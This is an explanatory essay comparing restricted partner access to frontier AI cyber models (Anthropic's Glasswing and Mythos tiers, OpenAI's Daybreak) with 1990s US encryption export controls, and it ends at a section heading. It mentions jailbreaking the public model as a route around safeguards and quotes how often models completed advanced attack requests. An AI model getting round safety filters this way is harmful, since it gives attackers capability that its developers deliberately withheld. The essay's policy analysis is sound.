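# Restricting the most capable AI models to approved partners: effects on diffusion and oversight

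## What restricted access is and what it is meant to achieve

Restricted access means letting only approved organisations use an AI model, or letting them use it with fewer safeguards than the public gets. Safeguards are the training, filters and monitoring that stop a model from helping with dangerous requests. Developers apply the practice to frontier models, the most capable that exist at a given time. The best-known example began on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic, the US company behind the Claude models, released Claude Mythos Preview to only about 50 organisations. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, runs a comparable programme. Axios reported in June 2026, in *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers*, that the companies were converging on selective access as a way to control their best hacking models while still selling them.

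These programmes respond to an old problem in computer security. Someone who discovers that a program mishandles a certain input can use that knowledge to repair the program or to break into the machines that run it. A model that makes such discoveries easy helps both defenders and attackers. Advanced biology raises a similar problem, and Anthropic now restricts access to capabilities in that field too.

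### Four ways to release a model

A developer's control over a model after release depends mostly on who holds the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone with a copy can run it without the developer. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, credit the researcher Irene Solaiman with describing release as a gradient from fully closed to fully open. Four points on that gradient matter here.

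At the open end, the developer publishes the weights. Users then have a complete copy of the model that they can retrain, build into other software and pass on, and the developer cannot recall it. This makes safeguards easier to remove. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, for under $200 of computing. Open weights also have substantial public benefits, including private use on people's own machines, reproducible research and the chance to audit the model without asking permission.

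Most people know public hosted access, in which the developer keeps the weights and users send requests over the network. Users have only an account and the answers they have received. The developer can monitor for abuse, close accounts, tighten the filters or retire the model, but it can't recall answers it has already given. Claude Fable 5.2 works this way. When its filters flag a question about cybersecurity or biology, a less capable model often answers instead, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page.

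Hosted access for approved partners is technically the same as ordinary hosted access, but is limited to organisations that a developer or a government has vetted. These partners don't receive the model's weights either. They get an account that others can't have, or looser filters on a model that others can use, and the developer can cancel either one.

The last point on the gradient is internal deployment, in which a developer uses a model it hasn't released. Outsiders have no access to the model, so the developer has none to revoke. OpenAI's Astra was in this position for part of the summer of 2026. In August, Axios reported in *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) that OpenAI had delayed Astra after it reached critical hacking abilities in safety tests. OpenAI now offers Astra with standard safeguards to customers who have no special approval.

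A developer can also choose a middle option between public release and partner-only access, giving customers the model's output without letting them use the model directly. Anthropic, in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), argued that the risk is greatest when a user can steer the model directly, and that someone who receives only a finished patch or a security alert can do much less harm. Since August 2026, its Claude Security product has run Mythos on customers' own code and returned a list of flaws with suggested fixes, but customers cannot prompt the model themselves.

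### Project Glasswing

Anthropic did not train Mythos Preview for hacking. According to Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, the ability came with better reasoning about code and greater autonomy. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found that Mythos Preview solved 73% of its expert-level hacking exercises. It was also the first model to complete the institute's 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network, succeeding in three of ten attempts, though the network had no active defenders. Anthropic also tested how often Mythos Preview and an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, could turn flaws that Opus 4.6 had found in the Firefox browser into working attacks. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. The software developer Simon Willison quoted this comparison in *Anthropic's Project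 Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026).

Anthropic let other organisations use the model through a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* page lists twelve launch partners, including Anthropic itself, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Cisco, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, but did not name them. Partners used the model through Anthropic's own interface or the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds, at $25 per million tokens (word fragments) of input and $125 per million of output. Anthropic set aside up to $100 million in usage credits, so many partners paid little at first. It also gave $4 million to open-source security organisations.

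The partners were to use the model defensively, on their own software and on open-source code. Mosk points out that all the launch partners are headquartered in the United States. Chinese and Russian companies could not join because Anthropic's terms already barred them from all its models. Independent researchers who make their living from bounties for finding flaws in other companies' software also got no access.

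On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to the project (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). Many worked in fields the first group had hardly covered, such as power, water and healthcare. Each had to meet security requirements before it could start. Anthropic chose organisations for which a compromise of their code would be catastrophic, and estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people. Demand far exceeded the number of places, and Axios reported that organisations had spent two months lobbying for one.

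### From a restricted model to restricted uses

In the June announcement Anthropic also wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built safeguards robust enough to release Mythos-level abilities to the public. One week later it released Claude Fable 5 to everyone, with filters that it had deliberately made too broad and expected to block some legitimate security work. Those filters help reconcile the release with the earlier statement. The release also changed what was restricted, because Fable 5 and the new Mythos 5 had the same base model, as The Decoder noted in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, and Mythos 5 dropped some of the filters for a small group of partners.

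Every later pair has followed this pattern. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes Fable and Mythos 5.1 as the same model with different levels of safeguards. The public may use Fable 5.1 to look for software flaws in source code. A weaker Opus model handles requests to write an attack that exploits a flaw, run a penetration test (a simulated break-in) or search compiled programs for flaws, as well as questions about research and development in the life sciences. The filters also lower Fable's test scores. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding benchmark, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. For version 5.2, Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* attributes such gaps to tasks where Fable's safeguards were triggered.

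The restriction now applies to certain uses as much as to a model. Members of the public who use Fable are already using the restricted model through a filter, and a jailbreak (a way of getting a model to answer requests that its safeguards should block) would give them some of what the partners have. After its own staff and outside firms tested Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards, Anthropic reported no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. In April, Mythos Preview had no public version for outsiders to try to jailbreak.

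Once Anthropic was restricting who got looser filters rather than who got the model, it could set more levels of access. On 6 October it merged Glasswing with an older program that had given vetted security teams looser safeguards on its Opus and Sonnet models. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes the result as three tiers, all of which include the current Mythos model.

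| Tier | Who may apply | Work it unlocks |
|---|---|---|
| Defense | Organisations and individuals, with no default limit on users | Incident response, malware analysis, checking whether reported flaws are real |
| Red Team | Organisations only, up to 75 users | Authorised penetration testing and the writing of exploits |
| Specialized | Organisations only, up to 25 users | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfers |

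Existing Glasswing members move into the Specialized tier, which the US government helps vet, according to Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026). Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets stricter terms for higher tiers. A Defense applicant must use multi-factor authentication and replace its access keys at least every seven days. The two higher tiers add background checks, organisation-controlled devices and limits on outbound network traffic. In every tier, Anthropic forbids extortion, election interference, mass destruction of data and a few other uses. By default it retains members' data to look for misuse, and it may narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies. Every tier covers security work on a member's own systems and independent bug bounty research, but members need separate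 approval to serve clients.

By October, restricted access had expanded from about 50 hand-picked organisations in April to anyone who could pass an identity check and show they had security work to do. A lone bug hunter on an ordinary paid plan can apply for Defense Access with a passport and perhaps a live selfie, and Anthropic aims to answer within two days. Defense Access is narrower than the access Glasswing members have, since it doesn't cover writing exploits.

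The Life Sciences Verification Program, a separate scheme for biology, gives scientists a Mythos model with safeguards that permit professional research and keeps all other safeguards on. Anthropic developed the program with the US government. When Mythos 5.1 came out, the program had only its first participants, and access to the model overall was limited to a set of US organisations.

### OpenAI's Daybreak

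OpenAI sells its security tools under the name Daybreak, and since August 2026 it has offered approved users two tiers. Daybreak Blue, for individuals and organisations, loosens the safeguards on some general models for work such as malware analysis and checking patches. Daybreak Red, for approved businesses, adds models trained specially for security research. A contract or a purchase doesn't guarantee entry to either tier, and OpenAI forbids customers to resell or pass on their access. Security firms that want to use the models for clients join a separate partner programme, but access to the model stays with the partner, as OpenAI put it in *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026).

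In *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), OpenAI reported how often its models carried out requests for advanced attack techniques, such as chaining several flaws together or bypassing a login. Its general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed 1.5% of the requests with normal safeguards and 2.0% under Daybreak Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, the specialised model in Daybreak Red, completed 95.0%. The two models were much closer in skill, so Red customers mostly gained a model that refuses fewer of these requests. The Cyber model did better on one benchmark for turning known flaws into working exploits, while Sol did better on a harder benchmark at its standard length and was also better at finding flaws and writing them up.

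The current specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, was released on 5 November. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* announcement describes a model that finds and validates exploitable flaws while staying within the scope that researchers set. Riley (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber*, identified it as a version of Astra. Members of Daybreak Red don't get it automatically, because OpenAI approves organisations for this model separately. Blue unlocks less as the general models improve, because GPT-6.2 Astra keeps its standard safeguards there and only Red loosens them. OpenAI thus restricts access in two ways. It loosens the filters on shared models only for approved users, and it keeps some separate models from the public entirely.

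### The case for a head start, and two doubts

Both companies defend restriction as a way to buy time. In June Anthropic forecast that many other developers would have models of Mythos's class within 6 to 12 months, and might release them without safeguards against misuse. If that is right, the capability will not stay scarce for long, and restriction is useful for letting the people who maintain important software find and fix its flaws first. OpenAI gives the same reason for Daybreak. Willison, who has no stake in either company, found the trade-off reasonable, but noted that calling a model too dangerous to release also generates publicity. Axios noted another commercial benefit, since selective access lets a laboratory earn money from a model it would otherwise have to hold back.

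One doubt about the case for restricting access is that the capability may spread anyway, so that the restriction mostly affects who supplies it. Anthropic's own forecast partly supports this doubt. Another is that restriction limits outside oversight. Anyone can examine an open-weight model, and anyone with an account can test Fable, but only people the developer has approved can see what Mythos does with the filters loosened. The developer therefore chooses who examines the model at the level of capability where outside checks matter most. This problem is a little smaller because Fable and Mythos share a base model, and the public can still study Fable's general behaviour.

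Three terms help in testing the first doubt. Diffusion is the spread of a capability to more users, developers and countries. Displacement is the move of users or developers to another supplier after one supplier restricts access. A head start is the time between approved partners getting a capability and others getting it from any source. If partners get it on date $t_p$ and the first outsiders on date $t_o$, the head start is

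$$H = t_o - t_p.$$

"From any source" in that definition means that the period ends when outsiders get a comparable ability from a rival's product, an open-weight model, a borrowed account or a jailbreak, even if the original developer never releases anything.

A general release would have made $H$ zero, so any positive $H$ is a delay. Displacement can shorten that delay, because customers who buy elsewhere give rivals a reason to catch up sooner. Distinguishing delay from displacement requires knowing where the excluded users went and what capability they got there. If they carry on with weaker tools until a comparable model arrives, and rivals improve no faster than before, the restriction has delayed diffusion. If they soon move to another supplier with much the same capability, the restriction has displaced them and hardly changed the number of people who have the capability.

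Users can also move to a less capable model. Chinese firms shut out of Glasswing could turn to models from DeepSeek, Qwen and others, but Mosk cites independent evaluations in which the Chinese models lagged well behind Mythos at finding and exploiting flaws. Those firms are a poor test of displacement because Anthropic had already cut off Chinese-owned companies in September 2025, seven months before Glasswing began. A better test would compare what users relied on before and after losing access to a model. Something close to that happened in June 2026, when the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

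## How the United States restricted encryption exports, and the ways around the rules

Long before the order of June 2026, the US government tried to limit a software capability to approved users. For decades it restricted the export of strong encryption, and in the 1990s it let American companies sell foreign banks and a few other kinds of customer encryption that they could not sell to others abroad. It lifted most of these restrictions in January 2000. Before then, the rules changed often, and people found ways around most versions of them.

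Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key, a secret number, can read it. The key's length in bits determines how many keys an attacker may have to try. A 40-bit key has $2^{40}$ possible values, or about 1.1 trillion. Each added bit doubles that number, so a 56-bit key takes 65,536 times as long to find as a 40-bit key, and a 128-bit key takes about $3 \times 10^{26}$ times as long.

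### Encryption as a munition

The Arms Export Control Act of 1976 gave the president power over exports of military goods, and the State Department's list of munitions included most encryption software. An American company generally needed a licence to sell such software anywhere but Canada, and officials decided case by case. According to the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), the State Department could take as long as it liked, no court could review its decision, and it did not have to consider whether foreign companies already sold an equivalent product. The Commerce Department, which handled goods with both civilian and military uses, had 120 days to decide and was legally required to consider foreign equivalents.

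The council concluded that the controls had two main purposes. The first was to delay the spread of strong encryption, because the government's intelligence agencies relied on reading foreign communications. Senior intelligence officials accepted that they would eventually lose some of this ability. The second was to see what companies were building and influence it, which the government could do whenever a company applied for a licence. Anthropic and OpenAI also want a delay, but to allow time for repairing software.

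In 1992 the government agreed with the Software Publishers Association, a trade body, on an easier export route for mass-market software with keys of up to 40 bits. The software had to use the RC2 or RC4 cipher and prevent users from altering the encryption. The company had to show that it had built the cipher correctly by encrypting a test message from the State Department and sending back the result. If the result was right, the product moved to the Commerce Department's more lenient list, and the company no longer needed approval for each sale. The State Department set out these conditions in a newsletter rather than in the Federal Register, where the government publishes its rules, so it could change them without asking for public comment.

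The council found no technical reason for choosing 40 bits and thought the figure was most likely a political compromise. Keys of that length were also weak enough that in January 1996 a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found one in eight days on a single $83,000 graphics computer.

Many companies responded by making weaker versions of their products to sell abroad. Netscape, which made one of the leading web browsers, offered a US edition with 128-bit keys and an international edition with 40-bit keys. This deliberately weakened encryption became known as export-grade encryption.

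### The move to the Commerce Department

President Clinton transferred control of commercial encryption exports to the Commerce Department in November 1996. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List to the Commerce Control List* (1996) set out the details on 30 December. Commerce normally had to take foreign competition into account, but the new rule made an exception for encryption. Clinton had determined that exports could do harm "even where comparable products are or appear to be available" from other countries. An exporter therefore could not get a licence by showing that a foreign rival already sold the same product.

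The rule kept the quick review of 7 or 15 days for 40-bit products. It also let a company export 56-bit products until the end of 1998 if the company promised to develop or sell products with key recovery, which let officials with legal authority read a user's encrypted data without the user's cooperation or knowledge. Few customers had asked for key recovery, and the government was using access to foreign markets to get companies to build it. The company had to submit a business plan explaining how it would keep its promise, and the bureau renewed the permission every six months only if the company had met the plan's milestones.

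Exporters also found that the Commerce Department could be slower than the State Department. The Bureau of Export Administration's rule of 22 September 1998, *Encryption Items*, summarised complaints from 45 organisations and individuals. More agencies now reviewed each application, and some destinations required a certificate from the customer about how it would use the product. A company with a licence for thirty countries had to apply for a new one to add another, whereas the State Department had accepted a letter. The bureau fixed that last problem in the rule.

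The key-recovery offer ended on schedule, but the government did not return to the 40-bit limit. From 31 December 1998, companies could export most 56-bit products after a technical review, without making any promise about key recovery, to every country except Cuba, Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Sudan and Syria.

The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) removed the limit on key length for encryption sold to individuals, businesses and other non-government users outside the seven countries on 14 January 2000. A company had to submit its product for a technical review, but it could start shipping 30 days after the bureau received a complete request, unless the bureau objected. Companies could also sell widely available retail products to foreign governments, but they needed a licence to sell them anything more specialised.

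The rule was even looser for public source code, the human-readable text of a program. Anyone could post free encryption source code on the internet without a review, as long as they sent the bureau a copy or e-mailed it the code's internet address. If someone in one of the seven countries then downloaded the code, the bureau would not treat the posting itself as a knowing violation.

US companies could also employ foreign nationals on encryption work more freely. US law treats giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country as an export, known as a deemed export. Before January 2000, a foreign programmer in California could need an export licence to work on an American company's encryption. Foreign employees of US computer companies no longer needed one after that, according to the Commerce Department announcement published by USIA (2000).

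### Strong encryption for favoured customers

Throughout the 1990s some customers abroad could get stronger encryption than the public. At first this depended largely on unwritten practice. The National Research Council reported that the State Department generally approved strong encryption for companies under US control and for banks, including foreign banks, but the council did not say how strong the encryption could be. Many of these licences covered 56-bit products, and a few covered longer keys.

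Officials favoured banks because they thought the world's financial system deserved strong protection, and because banks had been the main buyers of encryption when the policy began. Banks were also easier for the police to deal with than most users. When Microsoft (1997) announced its own export licence that June, it pointed out that the law already required banks to keep transaction records, and that banks had consistently handed them over in response to lawful requests. The government could therefore let banks have strong encryption without demanding a copy of the keys.

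Sellers often could not tell in advance whether a customer qualified, because officials' guidelines on foreign ownership needed a good deal of interpretation and many international businesses did not fit them neatly. The council described a break-in at a multinational company's customer support offices in China, where intruders apparently copied paper documents and computer files. Encrypting the files would have limited the damage, but the export rules had hampered the multinational's efforts to install encryption there. The site did not easily qualify for the exception because a Chinese company owned it.

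The bureau wrote the exceptions into its regulations in 1998. Its September rule let companies sell encryption of any key length to banks and other financial institutions in approved countries, without a separate licence for each customer. A rule of 31 December, also titled *Encryption Items* (Bureau of Export Administration, 1998), extended this to insurers, medical organisations, online shops and the foreign subsidiaries of US companies, with separate conditions for each group.

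| Customer | What it could use strong encryption for | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| US subsidiaries | Internal company work, including developing new products | None in the seven barred countries |
| Banks and insurers | Business finance and communication with their own customers | No messages between customers |
| Medical organisations | Securing health and medical transactions | No foreign drug makers or foreign military medical bodies; exporter reports names to the government |
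| Online shops | Buying and selling goods, software and related services | No foreign governments or arms makers; no general messaging; exporter reports names to the government |

Most customers also needed permission to pass the product to anyone else or to use it for another purpose. Under this exception, only US subsidiaries could receive source code and components for building their own encryption. Subcontractors and joint-venture partners of US companies still needed licences, but the bureau promised to look favourably on their applications if they would use the encryption to protect a US company's information.

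These rules are the closest precedent for the approved-partner programs of 2026. They controlled both who received the encryption and what the customer did with it, much as Anthropic's tiers allow some kinds of security work and not others. They also limited retransfer, as OpenAI does by banning partners from passing on access. But the bureau approved whole categories of customer, so any bank in a listed country qualified once the product had passed its review, whereas Anthropic chose its first Glasswing partners individually. A bank also kept a working copy of its encryption software, while an AI partner with hosted access does not get a copy of the model.

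### Browsers that switched on strong encryption

Selling a bank software with strong encryption did not help much if its customers' browsers had only weak encryption. A secure connection needs the same cipher at both ends, and a customer in Mexico or New Zealand usually had a 40-bit international edition of the browser. The government agreed to let the companies export browsers that used strong encryption only with approved sites, rather than approve strong browsers for everyone.

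The system, which Microsoft called Server Gated Crypto, relied on digital certificates, electronic documents that websites use to prove their identity. *Server Gated Cryptography*, from the University of Cambridge, explains that Netscape and Microsoft included strong encryption code in browsers for foreign users but disabled it by default. When a user connected to a site, the browser checked whether the site had a special certificate. If it did, both sides switched to 128-bit encryption. Otherwise, they used the strongest encryption normally available to both, generally 40-bit.

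Microsoft received its licence on 10 June 1997, and both Microsoft and Netscape announced their approvals on 24 June. Glenn (1997), in *Netscape, 128-bit export*, reproduced Netscape's announcement on a cryptography mailing list and asked whether the government would have access to the keys. Microsoft said in its own announcement that its licence did not require users to deposit their keys with anyone. According to Netscape's announcement, people abroad who already had its Communicator browser did not need a new version, so the strong encryption was already on their computers.

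Microsoft (1997) launched the system for banks on 9 September and said more than 20 would use it, including Wells Fargo, Bank of New Zealand and Produbanco in Ecuador. They would get their certificates from VeriSign, a private American company. In March 1999, the government let VeriSign sell the certificates to the newly favoured sectors as well. According to InternetNews' *VeriSign To Expand Sale of 128-Bit Certificates*, VeriSign checked that an applicant existed, that it had a right to its web address and that the government had already made it eligible.

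VeriSign had little competition. Cook (1999), in *Re: VeriSign OK'd for strong-crypto exports*, explained that a rival's certificates would work only if browsers already recognised the rival, and Netscape and Microsoft had been shipping browsers that recognised VeriSign for over a year. VeriSign charged $895 a year for a special certificate and $349 for an ordinary one. Cook worked for C2Net, which sold another way to get strong encryption, so he had a commercial reason to dislike the arrangement. The certificates also gave the US government some control over software made abroad. C2Net wrote its web server software, Stronghold, outside the United States and could sell it worldwide without American permission, but it still had to get a US export licence for Stronghold so that VeriSign could issue special certificates to sites that used it.

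The certificates also gave the government a way to withdraw approval. They expired every year, and Cook warned that their owners would be vulnerable to any change in the rules. Green (1997) had made a harsher prediction when the scheme was new, in a mailing-list post titled *Re: Verisign gets export approval*. He described a contract between Netscape, Microsoft, VeriSign and the government under which VeriSign would revoke a bank's certificate if the government stopped approving of the bank, and he called this a "MASTER-OFF switch". Green was a critic, and he did not quote the contract. Unmitigated Risk's *Understanding Server Gated Cryptography* confirms a narrower point, that issuers signed contracts promising to give these certificates only to authorised users.

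### Fortify

VeriSign could refuse a certificate to a website, but by October 1997 users could turn on strong encryption in their own browsers with a free program called Fortify. McKay, who wrote the program, explained in *Fortify for Netscape* (1997) that international versions of Netscape already had ciphers that could use longer keys. In the 40-bit mode, the browser still used a 128-bit key but sent 88 of the bits unencrypted, which left an attacker only 40 to guess. Fortify changed the browser in a few places so that it kept all 128 bits secret.

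The user ran Fortify once on a copy of Netscape. Fortify checked the file's size and digital fingerprint to confirm that it recognised the version, offered to keep a backup and then altered the program. After that, the browser used strong encryption with any website that supported it, whether or not VeriSign had approved the site. Users could reverse the change at any time, and McKay included the source code for people who did not trust a program from the internet.

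Fortify 1.1.0 came out five weeks after Microsoft launched its system for banks. McKay wrote at the time that he had seen no announcement of any approval for Netscape's version. Ordinary users with Fortify may therefore have had strong encryption in their browsers before the approved banks had the certificates to switch it on.

Users had to know that Fortify existed and install it, and it worked only with Netscape. As Cook noted, the certificates required no effort from users, which is why online shops were willing to pay for them. So the restriction still affected people who never thought about encryption, even though anyone who wanted to remove it could do so for free.

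Fortify worked much like a jailbreak of Claude Fable, but Netscape had fewer ways to respond than Anthropic does. Anthropic can tighten Fable's filters for every user at once, while Netscape could change only future versions of its browser, not the copies people had already altered.

### PGP and the investigation of Phil Zimmermann

Some strong encryption left the country without any licence. In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, an American software engineer, released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting e-mail and files. He had hurried to finish it because a Senate bill that year called on makers of communications systems to give the government a way to read what people sent. Zimmermann (1995) wrote in *Author's preface to the book* that he had wanted people to have PGP before the government could suppress such software. The proposal failed soon afterwards.

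Americans could legally use PGP and share it with one another, but the export rules applied when it crossed the border. In June 1991 someone posted it to Usenet, a collection of discussion groups that computers around the world copied from one another. Foreign users got it almost as soon as Americans did, and they could pass it on in the same way.

Federal prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for three years. The maximum sentence was 51 months in prison, Charles Arthur reported in The Independent. In January 1996 the US Attorney in Northern California closed the case and announced that his office would not prosecute anyone over the posting. He gave no reason. Zimmermann's lawyer, Dubois, suggested several in *News Release* (1996), including that Zimmermann had not broken the law and that prosecutors feared a court might rule that posting a program on an American site was not an export. Dubois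 also warned that exporting encryption software was still illegal.

Prosecutors could punish somebody for exporting PGP, but they could not get the program back. Zimmermann thought the investigation had made PGP more popular because it attracted reporters and gave the software what he called a "forbidden" flavor. By November 1994 he was calling PGP the most widely used e-mail encryption software in the world. Programmers in many countries had rewritten and extended it, leaving very little of his original code. People abroad had the source code and knew how to improve it, so they could have continued even if every American contributor had stopped work.

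### Source code in printed books

PGP's supporters also looked for a way to export it legally. The government controlled encryption software as a kind of weapon, but a ban on a book was much harder to justify. The State Department had already cleared the export of *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook by Bruce Schneier that contained source code. In 1995 MIT Press published PGP's source code as a book, and Zimmermann applied for the same clearance. He wrote openly that readers could scan the pages into a computer and turn them back into a working program.

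Bookshops sold the MIT Press book of PGP source code before it was clear whether exporting it was legal. *Reconstructing PGP 2.6.1 Sourcecode by Scanning and OCR'ing the MIT-Press Book* (1995), written at the University of Bremen, noted that anyone could buy the book, although its foreword mentioned that exporting it might be illegal. International distributors seemed to have ignored this warning. The writer wanted to know whether German law would allow somebody to publish the scanned code on the internet, or whether the authorities could demand that he destroy his copy.

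In December 1996, the Bureau of Export Administration issued a rule that left printed books of encryption source code outside its export regulations but kept the same text on disk subject to them. The bureau knew that people might scan such books and reserved the right to restrict them later.

Zimmermann's company, PGP Inc., used the exemption the following year. Gene Hoffman, one of its managers, recalls in *The History of Code is Free Speech* (2020) working out the plan with two of its lawyers. They printed the complete source code of PGP 5.0 in OCR-B, a typeface that scanners read easily. The code filled 12 volumes and about 6,000 pages. Activists bought the set in the United States in June 1997, before the program itself came out, and took it to Norway.

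Turning the books back into software was slow, because scanners misread characters and a single mistake could stop a program from working. More than 70 people spent over 1,000 hours on it, according to the organisers' account quoted in Financial Cryptography (2008). The organisers posted the code at the University of Oslo in August 1997. Ståle Schumacher, the Norwegian who led the project, told The Irish Times' *Publish and be scanned* that "everything about this is perfectly legal". According to IEEE Cipher's *PGP 5.0 Source Code Exported*, however, it was unclear whether any US court had approved this way of exporting software.

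An electronic copy of the program was already on a server in the Netherlands, presumably because someone had exported it illegally, so anyone who only wanted the program had not needed to wait for the books. The scanning project gave people and companies a version they could use without worrying about where it had come from.

Scanning the printed code also became much faster. *Surprisingly fast PGP5.5(i) scanning and proofreading* (Camphausen, 1998) reports that Schumacher and Teun Nijssen scanned and corrected the next version, PGP 5.5, in about 100 hours, without the large group of volunteers. The government could have made later exports of printed code illegal, but it had no practical way to remove the code already in Oslo or the volunteers' knowledge of how to scan and correct it.

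### Bernstein v. United States

In 1995 Daniel Bernstein sued to change the rules, with the help of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. As a doctoral student in mathematics at the University of California, Berkeley, he had wanted to publish a paper about an encryption system called Snuffle, together with its source code. The government required him to register as an arms dealer and get an export licence before he put the code online. He argued that this requirement violated his First Amendment right to free speech.

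The rules changed while the case was still in court. In May 1999 a three-judge panel of the federal appeals court for the western United States ruled two to one in Bernstein's favour, holding that source code was protected speech and that the restrictions on publishing it were unconstitutional. The government asked for a rehearing before a larger group of the court's judges, and later that year the court agreed and withdrew the panel's opinion.

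Unlike the release of PGP, a court ruling can be undone. But by the time the court might have reheard the case, the government had announced rule changes, effective January 2000, that let people publish free encryption source code after sending an e-mail. The Bureau of Export Administration said it made this change partly to take account of open-source software development. The lawsuit probably added to the pressure, but the government also faced complaints from exporters and possible competition from looser European rules, and it is hard to say how much each mattered.

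Bernstein challenged the new rules as well, this time acting as his own lawyer. In October 2003 the judge dismissed the case and told him to come back if the government made a "concrete threat" against him. His lawsuit ended without a lasting appeals court decision on whether the government may require a licence to publish code.

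## What the encryption controls delayed, displaced and damaged

The courts never settled whether the encryption controls were lawful, and people also disagreed about whether they worked. Critics pointed to the hundreds of encryption products on sale outside the United States. Supporters replied that much of the world's traffic was still unencrypted. Both could be right, because by the late 1990s anyone willing to look for strong encryption could find it, but most people used whatever came with their computer.

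### Encryption products made abroad

The best-known count of foreign encryption products came from George Washington University in June 1999. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999) listed 805 hardware and software products from 35 countries outside the United States, 149 more than in December 1997. Britain had 139 and Germany had 104. The team started from a database that the American company Trusted Information Systems had compiled between 1993 and 1997, and updated it by posting requests for information to mailing lists, reading trade magazines and searching the web.

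Americans for Computer Privacy, an industry-backed group that wanted looser controls, paid for part of the work. The count also depended on how hard the researchers looked. Mexico's total rose from one product to six because they came across five from a single company. They concentrated on finding new products and rechecked only some of the old ones, so the list may have included products no longer on sale.

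At least 167 of the products used one of five algorithms stronger than DES, the 56-bit standard the US government adopted in 1977. Many others used DES itself, which American companies could also export by then.

A product's label was also a poor guide to its strength. In 1996 the National Research Council read brochures and manuals for foreign products in an earlier version of the database and found serious weaknesses in several. One Danish product used DES but built the key from eight typed characters. A user who typed only lower-case letters was choosing from $26^8$ possible keys, or about 209 billion. That is less than a fifth of the number for a 40-bit key, so this product could be weaker than American export-grade software. The council had no reason to think that American stand-alone encryption products were better on average. Hoffman and colleagues, whose team had bought or downloaded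 a number of foreign products over the years, judged foreign and American products to be of similar quality.

Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar (2016) repeated the survey 17 years later in *A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products*. They listed about 600 products with help from readers of Bruce Schneier's security blog and newsletter, and found more on Wikipedia, in app stores and on GitHub. The final list had 865 products from 55 countries, including 546 foreign products. That is fewer foreign products than in 1999, but both counts are minimums, and very few products appeared in both surveys. Judging from marketing material, the researchers saw no difference in quality between foreign and American products. American products were still the most widely used.

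The 1999 survey counted encryption products, but nobody knows how many there would have been without export controls. It therefore can't show, as Schneier and colleagues say it does, that the controls had done nothing to reduce the availability of encryption around the world. Some foreign companies may have started making encryption because the controls kept American competitors away, and others may have given up because they couldn't get American components and source code.

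The later figures are also inconclusive. American products made up 59% of the database in December 1997 but only 35% of the 2016 list, 16 years after the government had lifted most of the controls. Different search methods may explain much of that change, but it suggests that foreign companies had many reasons besides the controls to make encryption.

### Business that moved abroad

Individual companies provide better evidence of displacement. Brokat, a German company founded in 1994, sold internet banking software. Hoffman and colleagues quoted a 1998 report by a committee that advised the US government on encryption exports. The committee said Brokat broke into the business by offering German banks stronger encryption than they could get in Netscape's or Microsoft's browsers. By 1998 it had half of the European internet banking market. Encryption brought in no more than 10% of its revenue,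 so the controls cost American companies sales of banking software as well as encryption.

By the time of that report, the US government had been letting approved foreign banks use strong encryption with American browsers for about a year. Brokat was still a major supplier and had expanded into other kinds of online commerce. The first adequate supplier has a large advantage because software is difficult to replace once a company has built it into its operations. The National Research Council had warned of this danger in 1996.

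Other foreign companies sold additions to American software. Baltimore Technologies, an Irish and British company, made a program that intercepted web traffic from browsers limited to 40-bit encryption and encrypted it with 128-bit keys. Its customers could keep their American browsers and replace only the encryption.

American companies could also have the encryption written abroad, as C2Net did with its Stronghold web server. The National Research Council noted that an American company could legally sell a friendly foreign company the source code of a product without encryption, and the foreign company could then add the encryption and sell the result from its own country. In February 1996 RSA Data Security, the American company behind the RC2 and RC4 ciphers, announced that it would fund Chinese government scientists to develop new encryption software. The council thought this software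 might be stronger than anything American companies could easily export.

Schneier (1999) reported in *International Cryptography* that RSA later bought the rights to an encryption product created in Australia. He also named American companies that had absorbed Swedish and Russian encryption firms. These deals do show that there was expertise abroad, as Schneier argued, but they are weaker evidence that the controls drove work out of the United States, because he didn't say why each company made its purchase.

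Moving the work abroad also had legal risks. A representative of a large American bank told the council that the bank's encryption software could fall under American export rules if a US citizen worked on it in England.

Nobody managed to measure how much business the controls displaced. The Software Publishers Association told the council about one company that lost a third of its revenue because it could not sell DES-based encryption to a foreign firm. Government officials thought the industry's figures were considerably overstated. Some foreign customers expected such a long wait for a licence that they never approached an American seller, and those lost sales were almost impossible to count. Estimates of the affected market ran from several hundred million dollars a year to many tens of billions, and the council could not narrow that range.

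### Why most people went without strong encryption

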